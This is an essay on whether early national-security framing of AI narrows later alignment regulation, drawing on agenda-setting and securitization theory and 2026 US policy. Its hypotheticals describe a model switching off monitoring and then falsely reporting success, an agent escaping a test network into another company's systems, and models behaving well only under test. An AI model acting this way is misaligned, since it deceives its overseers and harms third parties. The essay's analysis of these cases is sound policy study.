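# How Framing AI as a National Security Issue Shapes Later Safety Policy

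## The claim and the terms it needs

Governments can treat artificial intelligence as a technology that may fail and hurt people, or as a national security asset to guard from rivals and a weapon to keep out of the wrong hands. In June 2026 President Trump set up a process for reviewing the most capable AI models before release. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models it covers. The text of his order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not call for testing whether a model does what its developers intend. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes "an apparent shift in focus from AI safety" to AI security since a 2023 order that Trump rescinded on his first day back in office.

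The lock-in argument is that framing AI as a security issue early on settles who decides and with what tools, and that this does lasting harm to rules meant to keep AI systems under control. The opposing argument is that hardly any such rules would exist without the security frame. Both arguments depend on a few terms that people in the field use loosely.

### Frontier models and what can go wrong with them

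A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading American ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or training compute. The boundary therefore moves with every major release, and someone has to keep updating it. In the American review, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities.

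Suppose a company finishes such a model. If a criminal asks it to write ransomware and it does, that is misuse, meaning that a person intends the harm and the model helps. If a foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) and runs it without the company's safeguards, that is model theft. If an honest engineer asks the model to speed up a program, and it switches off the monitoring that slows the program down and then reports that all is well, the model is misaligned, even though nobody has attacked anything.

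An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers intend and does not undermine their oversight. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way. Hacking ability, by contrast, is a capability, or something a model can do when it tries. Two models may score the same on a hacking test even if one breaks into computers only when asked and the other does so whenever it would help finish a task. Propensities are also hard to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass.

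### Safety and security

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. Safety deals with unintended harm, while security deals with deliberate attack. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob recomputes the checksum, and if it doesn't match, he knows that noise has garbled the message. The checksum is useless against Eve, an attacker who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against her.

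Qi and colleagues' *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm rather than by intent. Safety typically concerns harm that a system does to the world around it, and security concerns harm that malicious outsiders do to the system. The two schemes classify misuse differently. A criminal who uses a model to produce ransomware is a security problem if one goes by intent, but a safety problem if one goes by direction, since the model itself isn't harmed. Bengio and colleagues count malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks all as safety. The British government, by contrast, adopted the security label in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the renamed institute would deal only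 with harms that have a clear perpetrator, which the Center likened to vetting the pilot and never inspecting the aircraft.

From here on, safety means preventing harm from a system's own failures or ordinary use, and security means defence against people who intend harm, including through misuse or theft. The drawback of this convention is that much of the dispute then depends on how safety is defined, since a hacking test before release already counts as a safety measure under the broader usage. This is a reason to state the lock-in argument in terms of alignment rather than safety in general.

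### Which rules bear on alignment

Alignment-relevant regulation means rules that bear on whether a system is aligned, as distinct from whether outsiders can misuse or steal it. California's SB 53, a state law of 2025, supplies most of the existing American examples. The list runs as follows:

- Duties to report incidents in which a developer loses control of a model or a model deceives its developer. An analysis of the bill by the California State Assembly counts among "critical safety incidents" a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside tests meant to provoke it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives the deadlines: 15 days, or 24 hours where someone is in imminent danger of death.
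- Assessment of models that a company runs only in-house. Under SB 53 developers send such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.
- Evaluation before release for deception and loss of control, whether by the developer or by outsiders, with a published account of the results.
- Safety frameworks that developers must publish and keep up to date, and a ban on false statements about how well they comply.
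- Means for people to take over a system, roll it back or shut it down. The World Internet Conference recommends having these in place before deployment where the consequences may be hard to reverse.

Safety policy here excludes export controls, the prosecution of hackers and benchmarks of hacking ability. Rules on guarding model weights are harder to classify, because security measures that prevent theft may also stop a misaligned model from copying itself out. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers both the theft of weights and the loss of control.

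### The lock-in argument

A security frame presents an issue as one of national survival, rivalry with adversaries or defence against attack. A safety frame presents it as one of preventing harm from a technology's own failures or ordinary use. In those terms the argument runs:

1. The first widely accepted definition of a problem influences which government body receives it.
2. Under a security definition, the problem goes to defence, intelligence and trade-control bodies.
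3. Those bodies bring their own participants and their own tools.
4. Once the arrangement has settled, moving it is costly.
5. Tools built against adversaries fit alignment failures poorly.

Therefore, if a country frames AI as a national security issue early on, its alignment rules will be fewer, narrower or less open to scrutiny than they would otherwise have been.

Premises 1 to 4 concern government in general, so the history of other technologies can bear on them. Only premise 5 is about AI, and the conclusion depends on it, because lock-in would not harm alignment if tools built against spies and hackers also caught misaligned models. The conclusion also joins missing, narrow and secret rules with "or". If any of the three counts as evidence for the argument, almost nothing could count against it, so each outcome should be counted separately.

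They may also have different causes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes officials and companies who present AI as a race with a rival power, which makes any safeguard that takes time look like a strategic loss. This version of the security frame tends to lead to fewer rules. Officials who worry instead about hackers and hostile states getting hold of dangerous models may be willing to make rules, but those rules will focus on these threats.

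### What would count against it

Premise 1, that the first definition of a problem influences which body handles it, would fail if existing statutes or administrative convenience usually decided the matter regardless of the definition. The 2023 US executive order on AI is a difficult case for this premise, because it came first and leaned towards safety but lasted less than fifteen months. A defender can reply that the order's definition was never widely accepted. That may be true, but then we need a way to tell whether a definition is widely accepted before we know the outcome.

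Technologies that officials defined as security matters but left to civilian regulators would count against premise 2. The 2026 order is mixed evidence because it lists the Treasury first among the lead departments but has the NSA's director make the decision on each model. A security body that let outsiders into its procedure would count against premise 3, which concerns participants and tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that independent research centres assess the hacking evaluations and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish the criteria for companies that get early access to models. If the government adopted the proposal and it worked, premise 3 would look much weaker.

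Premise 4, that a bad start becomes a lasting one, would be false if reversals were quick and easy. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on slowing AI development, argues that once officials think in terms of national survival, they see China rather than AI as the threat. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area.) It offers as precedent the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. But it also predicts a brief period after a frightening accident when even a settled security framing could be reversed, provided that the public blames the AI itself rather than terrorists or a rival state. An arrangement that lasts would not by itself confirm the premise, because a continuing threat may be what keeps it in place.

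The best objection in the literature is to premise 5. Lin and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, hold that safety often depends on security, because attackers can target the safety mechanisms themselves. A hijacked car may crash however well it drives. The story of Alice and Bob also seems to count against the premise, since a code with a secret key detects both Eve's tampering and line noise. But the code cannot detect that Alice wrote the wrong message, and a misaligned model is much closer to that case. Its fault arose during training, and nobody has stolen or tampered with its weights. A record of security reviewers finding such faults with the tools they already have, and acting on them, would refute premise 5.

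The conclusion is comparative, so thin rules alone do not show that the security frame had an effect. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. If countries without a strong security frame do no better than the United States, the frame explains little. Secrecy is also not limited to security bodies. SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's public-records law, according to a digest on the legislative tracker Plural Policy. The degree of secrecy still differs, because developers in California must publish a report on each new frontier model, whereas the White House completed its federal review framework in August 2026 and had still not published it when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October.

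### What "early" means

Here, a choice of frame is early if a government makes it before binding rules exist. By that standard, federal policy on frontier models was still at an early stage in June 2026. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it.

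People can fairly contest the label "early". California and the European Union already had binding rules by then, and the EU's AI Act had reached its first compliance deadline in February 2025. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the Commerce Department removed two Anthropic models from public access on 12 June by applying export controls to them. If that turned the voluntary process into a de facto licensing system, as the Center believes, the early period ended ten days after the order. Bengio and colleagues judge "too early" by evidence, not by law. They warn that policymakers who act before they understand a risk may entrench measures that do not work. This is close to the lock-in argument without the security frame, and it applies equally to premature safety rules.

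### The opposing argument

People who welcome the security frame compare it with having no federal rules at all. An earlier safety frame had already failed in Washington. Trump rescinded the 2023 order, and at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Sixteen months later the same administration was asking to see models before their release. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, reads the new order as an attempt to reconcile hostility to regulation with the recognition that the government had to respond to a serious national security risk. A commentator in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* who thinks the order is a mistake still called it a "fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration.

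The evidence for political support is therefore good, and the case on testing capacity is plausible. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency is taking a key role in the new testing programme. A civilian office would struggle to match its ambition to see every model. Security rules may also arrive sooner. A commentary from ORF Middle East, a think tank, contrasts the years of consultation behind the EU's AI Act with security measures that officials can take by enforcing existing cybersecurity and data-protection rules. The case is weak on funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, and that the Treasury, which must now set up a clearinghouse on software vulnerabilities, had not specifically requested 2027 funds for it.

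All this helps alignment only if the gains carry over. They might, because armed forces and spy agencies want to use frontier models and have no use for ones that disobey. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires that AI systems in national security work be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and requiring systems to be steerable and controllable comes close to requiring alignment. Security thinking has also led to restraint before. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* mentions the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but calls this route to slower AI development fragile.

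Some evidence counts against the opposing argument. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the order took effect. If the NSA gains capacity while the civilian unit stops publishing, outsiders learn less than they did before. The opposing argument would be largely right if early access to every frontier model led reviewers to test for deception and loss of control, but it would be seriously weakened if, some years on, they still looked only for hacking ability.

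## How the definition of a problem selects who decides

The lock-in argument's first premise is that an early and widely accepted definition influences which government body receives a problem. The idea behind it is much older than AI policy. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a political conflict depends on how far its audience joins in, so the losing side wants to involve more people and the winning side wants to keep them out. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theories that grew out of this idea, describes a competition to "privatize" or "socialize" conflict. People compete partly through how they describe the issue. Legislators can leave smoking at work alone if it is described as a private matter between employers and staff, but they have a reason to step in if it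 is described as harming coworkers.

Schattschneider did not test this systematically. Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero (2007), in *Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions*, tested it in six American states. They counted the people from outside the legislature who testified on each state's workplace smoking bill and scored the bill's strength. Utah had the strongest law and 65 outside witnesses, while Louisiana had the weakest and three. Among the other four states, stronger bills had more witnesses, except that Florida (42 witnesses) passed a weaker law than South Dakota (29). The type of ideological argument that witnesses used had no clear relationship with the result. This counts against the view that wording matters in itself, though wording may still affect who testifies. Six states are too few to settle the matter, and a bill that is already popular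 may attract both witnesses and votes.

### Image, venue and monopoly

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, then at Texas A&M University, developed Schattschneider's idea into a theory of how American policy changes over decades. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), they set out to explain how industries as powerful as nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco can lose.

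A policy image is the shared understanding of what an issue is about, and it mixes facts with feeling. Cairney lists about ten ways to see smoking, including health, employment, customs revenue and civil liberties. Governments restrict tobacco when they see it as a health problem and support it when they see it as an industry. People can attend to only a few aspects of an issue at a time, so one image tends to crowd out the others.

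A venue is a body with authority to decide, such as an agency, a congressional committee, a court or a state legislature. Most issues could go to several venues. A policy monopoly exists where a small set of institutions controls an issue and few people question the image of the issue that justifies their control. Its members keep others away by presenting the issue as solved, dull or too technical for laymen. American tobacco policy worked this way in the mid-twentieth century. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* describes an "iron triangle" of Congress, the Agriculture Department and the tobacco business, with politicians from tobacco-growing states on key committees. The federal government did not seriously restrict advertising or public smoking, and by 1954, 47% of American adults smoked.

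People who lose inside a monopoly can go venue shopping, which means taking the issue to a different body in the hope of a more favourable decision. They have to describe the issue in a way that puts it within that body's authority. If they succeed, the new body calls its own witnesses, whose testimony spreads the new description and gives officials elsewhere a reason to claim authority over part of the issue too. This cycle continues until the old monopoly breaks up or its members shut the newcomers out.

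Pesticides illustrate the loop. In 1957, according to Baumgartner and Jones, officials at the Department of Agriculture persuaded others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed virtually the entire South from the air. The public then associated pesticides with progress and the end of malaria, but two decades later it associated them with cancer and toxic waste. In 1970 an environmental subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee, rather than the Agriculture Committee, held hearings on the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. Weedkillers had become a health question, and people with authority on health were answering it. The record includes testimony from the director of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences and the *Statement of Dr. Arthur H. Westing* (1970), by a biologist.

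Critics of pesticides needed ten years to break the old arrangements, according to Cairney, who follows Baumgartner and Jones. They won only in part. Regulators banned DDT and several other potent chemicals, but by 1994 farm use of pesticides was double its level in the early 1960s. Moving an issue to a new venue changes who decides, but it may not change much in practice.

### Why policy stands still and then jumps

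Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, compare a stable policy area to a room with a thermostat. When pressure pushes policy one way, negative feedback pushes it back, as when a rival group mobilises or a committee restrains an agency that has strayed. Under positive feedback, a change makes further change more likely, as when investors buy a share because its price is rising.

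Policy areas switch between slow and rapid change because governments have limited attention. Governments handle thousands of issues at once by leaving each to a small community of specialists, who adjust policy a little at a time. Congress and the president can take up only a few issues themselves. When an issue moves beyond its specialists to Congress and the president, new people describe it in new ways, and policy can change a lot quickly. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, give the example of crime. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

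They also tested the general pattern on sixty categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If officials adjusted budgets smoothly to circumstances, the yearly percentage changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Instead, the changes cluster tightly around a central peak, with fewer moderate changes and far more extreme ones than a bell curve would produce. This is good evidence that policy usually changes little and occasionally changes sharply. It is weaker evidence that images and venues are the reason, because other models of budgeting, such as John Padgett's from 1980, also predict occasional radical changes.

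The theory already contains a version of lock-in. Baumgartner and colleagues write that when a wave of attention breaks up a monopoly, the changes "may be locked in" by new institutions, which stay in place after the public has lost interest. A wave of enthusiasm can have the same effect, as in their main case, civilian nuclear power, where early enthusiasm built a monopoly that critics later attacked. On this account, the important moment for AI policy is when officials write new procedures and assign someone to run them.

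### What counting hearings can show

Baumgartner and Jones followed eight issues through the twentieth century, from air transport to child abuse. They coded magazine and newspaper coverage, congressional hearings and the founding of interest groups, and added what they call "reality checks", figures on how bad the underlying problem was. The two series that matter most for premise 1 are the tone of press coverage, positive or negative, which tracks an issue's image, and the number of hearings in each committee, which tracks its venue. If a committee that has never dealt with pesticides suddenly holds several hearings on them, it is claiming jurisdiction over the issue.

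Such counts would help the lock-in argument, which needs a way to tell whether a definition is widely accepted before the outcome is known. If nearly all coverage has described AI in one way for some years, and the same few committees have held nearly all the hearings, the definition is widely accepted, whatever happens next.

The counts are much less informative about cause. They can show that coverage turned hostile before new committees got involved, and the reality checks can rule out the simplest alternative, that the problem had just got worse. But Baumgartner and colleagues say outright that they cannot tell whether the press, the public or Congress was the primary cause in the case of crime policy. The causation may also run the other way, from the venue to the definition. *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner, 1995) analysed all hearings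 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986. Strict rules govern which committee may consider a bill, but a committee has far more freedom to hold a hearing with no bill attached. Ambitious chairs use such hearings to claim new issues, and the committees' jurisdictions changed considerably over the period. A chair who wants an issue has every reason to describe it in a way that fits the committee.

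In national security, the method will also tend to undercount the bodies that matter most to the lock-in argument, because classified reviews and closed briefings leave little trace in newspapers or hearing records.

### Tools in search of problems

John Kingdon, another political scientist, explained in 1984 why some issues reach the agenda and others don't. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, summarises the model as three more or less independent streams. In one, people come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a shocking event or a new statistic. In another, specialists work on solutions and discard any that are unfeasible or unacceptable. The third is politics, meaning public mood, lobbying and who holds office. Policy changes when someone joins a problem to a solution at a politically good moment. In 1992, for example, the Environmental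 Protection Agency classed second-hand smoke as a carcinogen, and many states took up workplace smoking laws around the same time.

Because the streams are separate, a solution can exist before its problem does. An instrument constituency is a group of people attached to a particular policy tool, perhaps because they designed it, run it or earn a living from it, who look for problems it could solve. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes something close to this in Idaho. In 2019 the legislature debated software that estimates which defendants are safe to release before trial. Reformers hoped it would help replace money bail. The American Bail Coalition, whose industry depends on money bail, strongly supported a bill to regulate the software. Supporters first argued that the software might be racially biased. When that met resistance, they kept backing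 the bill but presented it as the answer to a different problem, that nobody could see how the software worked. The sponsor dropped the requirement to prove the software free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

Premise 1 assumes that a problem is defined first, then assigned to a body, which then chooses a tool. In Idaho the order was closer to the reverse. Something similar may be true of AI and export controls. The Commerce Department had licensing powers, and staff who knew how to use them, long before it applied them to two Anthropic models in June 2026. If officials define a problem partly by the tools they already have, persuading them to talk about AI differently will achieve little as long as the same people hold the same tools.

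### One intrusion, five descriptions

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, on a hacking exercise in a network that is meant to be isolated. The agent finds a security flaw in the isolation, enters an unrelated company's network, takes a helpful file and uses it to complete the exercise. Nobody told it to leave the test network, and the logs record every step.

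| Described as | Who would take it up | What they would ask | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crime | The FBI and federal prosecutors | Did a person mean to break in? | Charge that person |
| A defective product | A civil court | Did a defect or carelessness cause the damage? | Award compensation |
| An export | The Commerce Department | Who abroad could get hold of the model? | Require a licence |
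| A cyber capability | The National Security Agency | How good is the model at hacking? | Bring it under the federal review |
| An alignment failure | California's Office of Emergency Services, if the event is reportable; federal testers, if the developer agrees | Why did the agent leave the exercise, and would it do so again? | Receive a report; run further tests |

The same log has a different meaning in each row. Reviewers of cyber capability would note how quickly the agent got in, but the model's score measures only skill, so it would not reflect that the agent went where nobody had sent it. For an alignment researcher, the main finding is that the agent left the test without being asked to, and its speed matters mostly as a measure of how much damage such behaviour could do. Prosecutors might well drop the case once satisfied that the engineers had meant to run a sealed test. A lawsuit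 could reveal the most to the public, because the injured company could demand the developer's internal documents and use them in open court.

The example supports a weaker version of premise 1 than "selects" suggests. These descriptions are compatible. The company could sue while the FBI investigated and the Commerce Department considered a licence, so a new definition may add a decision-maker without removing any. One body shuts the others out only if it has legal priority or classifies the logs so that nobody else can read them.

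The last row also has less in it than the others because Congress has passed laws against breaking into computers and laws on exports, but has not made misalignment an offence or given any agency the duty to investigate it. This has little to do with framing. If no statute covers a problem as described, no agency is responsible for it, however many people accept the description. In cases like this, much of what premise 1 attributes to the definition is due to existing statutes.

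### When the theory supports lock-in

A theory that explains both stability and sudden change could fit almost any history. It doesn't predict when a policy monopoly will fall, and Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that policy communities differ considerably in how well they resist outsiders. So the fact that security officials got to AI first does not imply that they will keep control of it. The theory supports that conclusion only if one image of AI has no serious competitor, outsiders are indifferent or unable to take part, no other body has both the authority and the will to act, and the first wave of attention has left behind organisations or laws that last after that attention fades.

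The condition about other bodies is hard to meet in American government. Baumgartner and Jones point out that the settlement that cost the tobacco industry hundreds of billions of dollars came mostly from legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. The committees that had protected the industry did not produce it. For AI, California's SB 53 already gives a state office a role that no security agency controls.

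Outsiders are more likely to be indifferent or excluded under a security frame than under most others. Critics of pesticides could read about dead wildlife and sick farm workers and then bring scientists to a Senate hearing, but critics of a classified benchmark can't see the results they would need to criticise. Secrecy therefore probably protects a security monopoly from outside challenge better than dullness protected older monopolies.

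Time also matters more for AI than it did for farm chemicals. A monopoly that lasts ten years is short-lived by this theory's standards, but frontier models go through several generations in a couple of years. So a monopoly that eventually collapses could still outlast the period when alignment rules would have made the most difference.

### Agenda-setting studies of AI

Research on early American AI policy gives some idea of whether these conditions held before the current dispute. Schiff analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages, that the federal government had listed as key AI strategy, and coded each paragraph for problems, solutions and frames. Innovation appeared as a frame in 59 documents, ethics in 57 and geopolitics in 37, and 36 documents used all three, so no single image of AI had prevailed.

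The evidence cited in the documents was far more one-sided than the frames. Schiff classed nearly 96% of the events, and 84% of the statistics and other indicators, as traditional, meaning economic, technical, military or geopolitical. Wrongful arrests and biased hiring software, which newspapers covered widely, hardly appeared. This suggests that officials had adopted the language of ethics without much changing what they counted as a problem. It does not show that a security frame dominated, because the traditional category combines economic growth with military rivalry. Schiff also coded everything alone, and the documents come mostly from the executive branch, so they leave out most of what happened in Congress.

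A later study, Schiff (2024), *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, covers some of that gap. It compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019, to see whose attention moved with whose. In weeks when public posting about AI was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 22% more about AI than their average. The effect was almost as large for messages about innovation. It was not statistically significant for messages about ethics or competition with China, and it was close to zero for competition. Yet the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned competition rose from almost nothing to about a quarter over the three years.

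Members of Congress began to talk about AI as a contest between nations without any visible push from the public, as one would expect if the frame came from specialists. Schiff suggests that legislators may look only to experts on such matters. But the result rests on just 187 congressional messages about competition, and people who post about AI on Twitter are not typical of the public. Schiff also warns that the correlations do not prove causation. Ethics also grew faster than competition in the same messages, from almost nothing to about half.

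The closest thing to a direct test of premise 1 is a survey of state legislators by Jacobson and colleagues. They asked 129 legislators, about 2% of those they had written to, whom lawmakers should listen to on AI. Both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions, and third on security and economic competitiveness. The shift is small, but only the description of the issue changed.

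Their case studies include two bills that went through Colorado's legislature a year apart. In 2021 lawmakers treated AI in insurance pricing as a matter of discrimination and consumer protection. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill, and ten insurance associations were among those who opposed it or wanted major changes. No academics testified, and the vote split on party lines. In 2022 a bill on facial recognition raised racial bias as one concern among several. Six academics testified, more than any other group, and all of them supported the bill. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for this one. The venue was the same both times, so it can't explain the difference. But the bills also differed in substance, since the insurance bill imposed duties on a large private industry and the facial recognition bill mainly restrained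 police forces and schools.

In such cases, supporters of a measure choose which established policy area to attach a new issue to, such as criminal justice or consumer protection, and they take on that area's allies and enemies. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping" and found that it was easiest between 2019 and 2022, when AI did not yet belong to an established policy area. As AI became attached to causes already associated with one party or the other, votes across party lines became harder to get.

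## Security frames and how AI acquired them

Baumgartner and Jones treat national security as one policy image among many. Some scholars of international relations think it is special, because people who accept it let their government take actions they would otherwise oppose. These scholars use the term securitization for the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies exceptional measures.

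### Security as a claim to special powers

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver draws on an idea from the philosophy of language, that saying certain things is itself an act. Someone who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise by saying it. Wæver argues that the word "security" works in a similar way. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to stop it.

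Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their theory has five parts: a speaker, an audience, something to protect, a threat to its survival, and exceptional measures against that threat. In 2003, for instance, Tony Blair (the speaker) told Parliament and the British public (the audience) that Iraqi weapons of mass destruction (the threat) endangered Britain and its allies (the things to protect), and he proposed an invasion (the exceptional measure). Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, but the theory applies whether or not a threat is real, as long as the audience accepts it.

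It is often hard to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. Blair never won over the public, but a vote in Parliament was enough for him to go to war. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, uses this case to distinguish moral support from formal consent. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde require only that a claim gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, which many later scholars have found too vague to apply. Some treat a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but the lock-in argument requires a sign that comes before the outcome.

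A better approach is to identify the people whose consent the speaker needed, whom the review calls the "enabling audience". This audience has been small for American AI policy, so a president who sees AI as a security issue has very few people to persuade. Presidents have made most of the policy by order, and the Commerce Department can tighten export controls without a vote in Congress.

Officials can also treat something as a security matter without announcing it, for example by classifying test results or requiring clearances. Scholars who study such routines focus less on speeches than on who handles an issue and what tools they use. Officials' speeches about AI have not always matched the tools they used.

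Wæver is wary of securitization. People in power can use it for their own ends, and calling pollution or migration a security problem gives the state a leading role in dealing with it, which is "not always an improvement". He and his co-authors generally preferred desecuritization, the reverse process, in which an issue returns to ordinary political bargaining.

### Threats, risks and the protection of humanity

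People can raise the alarm about AI without naming an enemy. In a threat-based frame, an adversary is about to do harm, so the government must act fast and often in secret. In a risk-based frame, harm may come from many diffuse causes, and the government takes precautions through routine regulation, such as monitoring, reporting and safety margins. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) takes this distinction from research on climate policy. It distinguishes both frames from normal politics, in which people weigh an issue against other things they want.

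Suppose officials learn that frontier models can help design pathogens. Officials using a threat-based frame will ask which terrorists or hostile states want to use the models this way and try to deny them access. Officials using a risk-based frame will ask what harm the models might do in anyone's hands and require every developer to test for it. The risk-based frame overlaps with the safety frame, though it still treats the issue as one of security and may cover attackers as well as accidents. The lock-in argument is mainly about the threat-based frame.

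Both frames usually protect a country. In macrosecuritization, the thing to protect is larger than a state, for example humanity. Buzan and Wæver had argued that states dominate security politics because they so easily come to see each other as threats, while claims about the whole world struggle to find an audience. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) they asked whether more was going on above the level of states than they had allowed. Since macrosecuritization concerns what needs protection, it can go with either kind of danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's classification of texts on AI gives an example of each combination:

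| | Threat-based | Risk-based |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the nation | The National Security Commission on AI, on rivalry with China | President Biden's 2023 executive order, on testing and regulation |
| Protects humanity | The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which puts extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war | Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, on research and international governance |

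The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement could as easily go in the right-hand column, because it uses the word "risk" and names no enemy. A misaligned model also fits poorly in the left-hand column, because nobody intends the harm it does. Officials who think in terms of threats can address misalignment only if they treat the model itself as the adversary or worry that an adversary's model will be misaligned.

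### Humanity against the nation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so often fail to act on dangers to everyone. His own summary, included in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, is that the outcome depends on the great powers because there is no world government to act for humanity. In each great power, people who say that a technology endangers humanity compete with people who say that a rival endangers the nation. When the second group prevails, each power puts its own strength first, and fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears attributes the result to the stability of the balance of power, the influence and interest of the domestic groups on each side, and leaders' beliefs about the threats.

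One of his three cases is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the American proposal, which began as a report to President Truman in March 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would own and control every dangerous part of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and national governments would keep only harmless activities. Bernard Baruch took a version of it to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and insisted on keeping its veto. By the end of the year, the talks were deadlocked.

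Each government could believe that atomic war endangered everyone and still find the other's order of events too risky. This fits Sears's argument. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, also finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support. A lack of support therefore does not fully explain the failure in 1946.

A humanity frame needs somebody to speak for humanity, and whoever does so has interests too. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object that powerful states or a "global security elite" may pass off their own interests as everyone's and claim emergency powers on that basis. They are responding to Sears's proposal for a security policy centred on human survival and do not discuss the Baruch Plan, but the plan illustrates their point. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed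 on humanity's behalf to keep them until everyone else had submitted to inspection. To Moscow, this was an American national frame presented as a humanity frame. If Moscow was right, no great power had really adopted the humanity frame, so the case doesn't show that frame losing to a national one.

*Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) offers another explanation for the same failures, based on ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of identity. A country that sees itself as a nuclear power may refuse to disarm even when disarmament would make it safer.

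National interest can also serve the common interest. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons to reduce the risk that they would spread to its adversaries. States dismantled such programmes for their own reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, another of Sears's cases. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect something similar with AI if governments mainly fear dangers they share, such as terrorists with capable models or the loss of control over a system, and the opposite if governments mainly fear that a rival will win. What a government chooses to fear may therefore matter more than whether it wants to protect its own people or everyone.

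Sears's argument supports only part of the lock-in argument, because it concerns agreements between great powers and most existing alignment rules are domestic. California, for example, did not need China's consent to require reports of models that deceive their developers.

### The American record to the end of 2025

The American military was paying for AI research long before anyone proposed to regulate it. By 1983, machine intelligence had been a military research goal for several decades, according to *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020). In October of that year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, announced a programme to build "machine intelligence technology". DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised large gains in both national security and economic strength. Japan had recently started an ambitious computing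 project called the Fifth Generation, and according to the essayist Gwern, supporters of the DARPA programme used it to lobby Congress for money. The Defense Department spent about a billion dollars on the programme before it ended in 1993.

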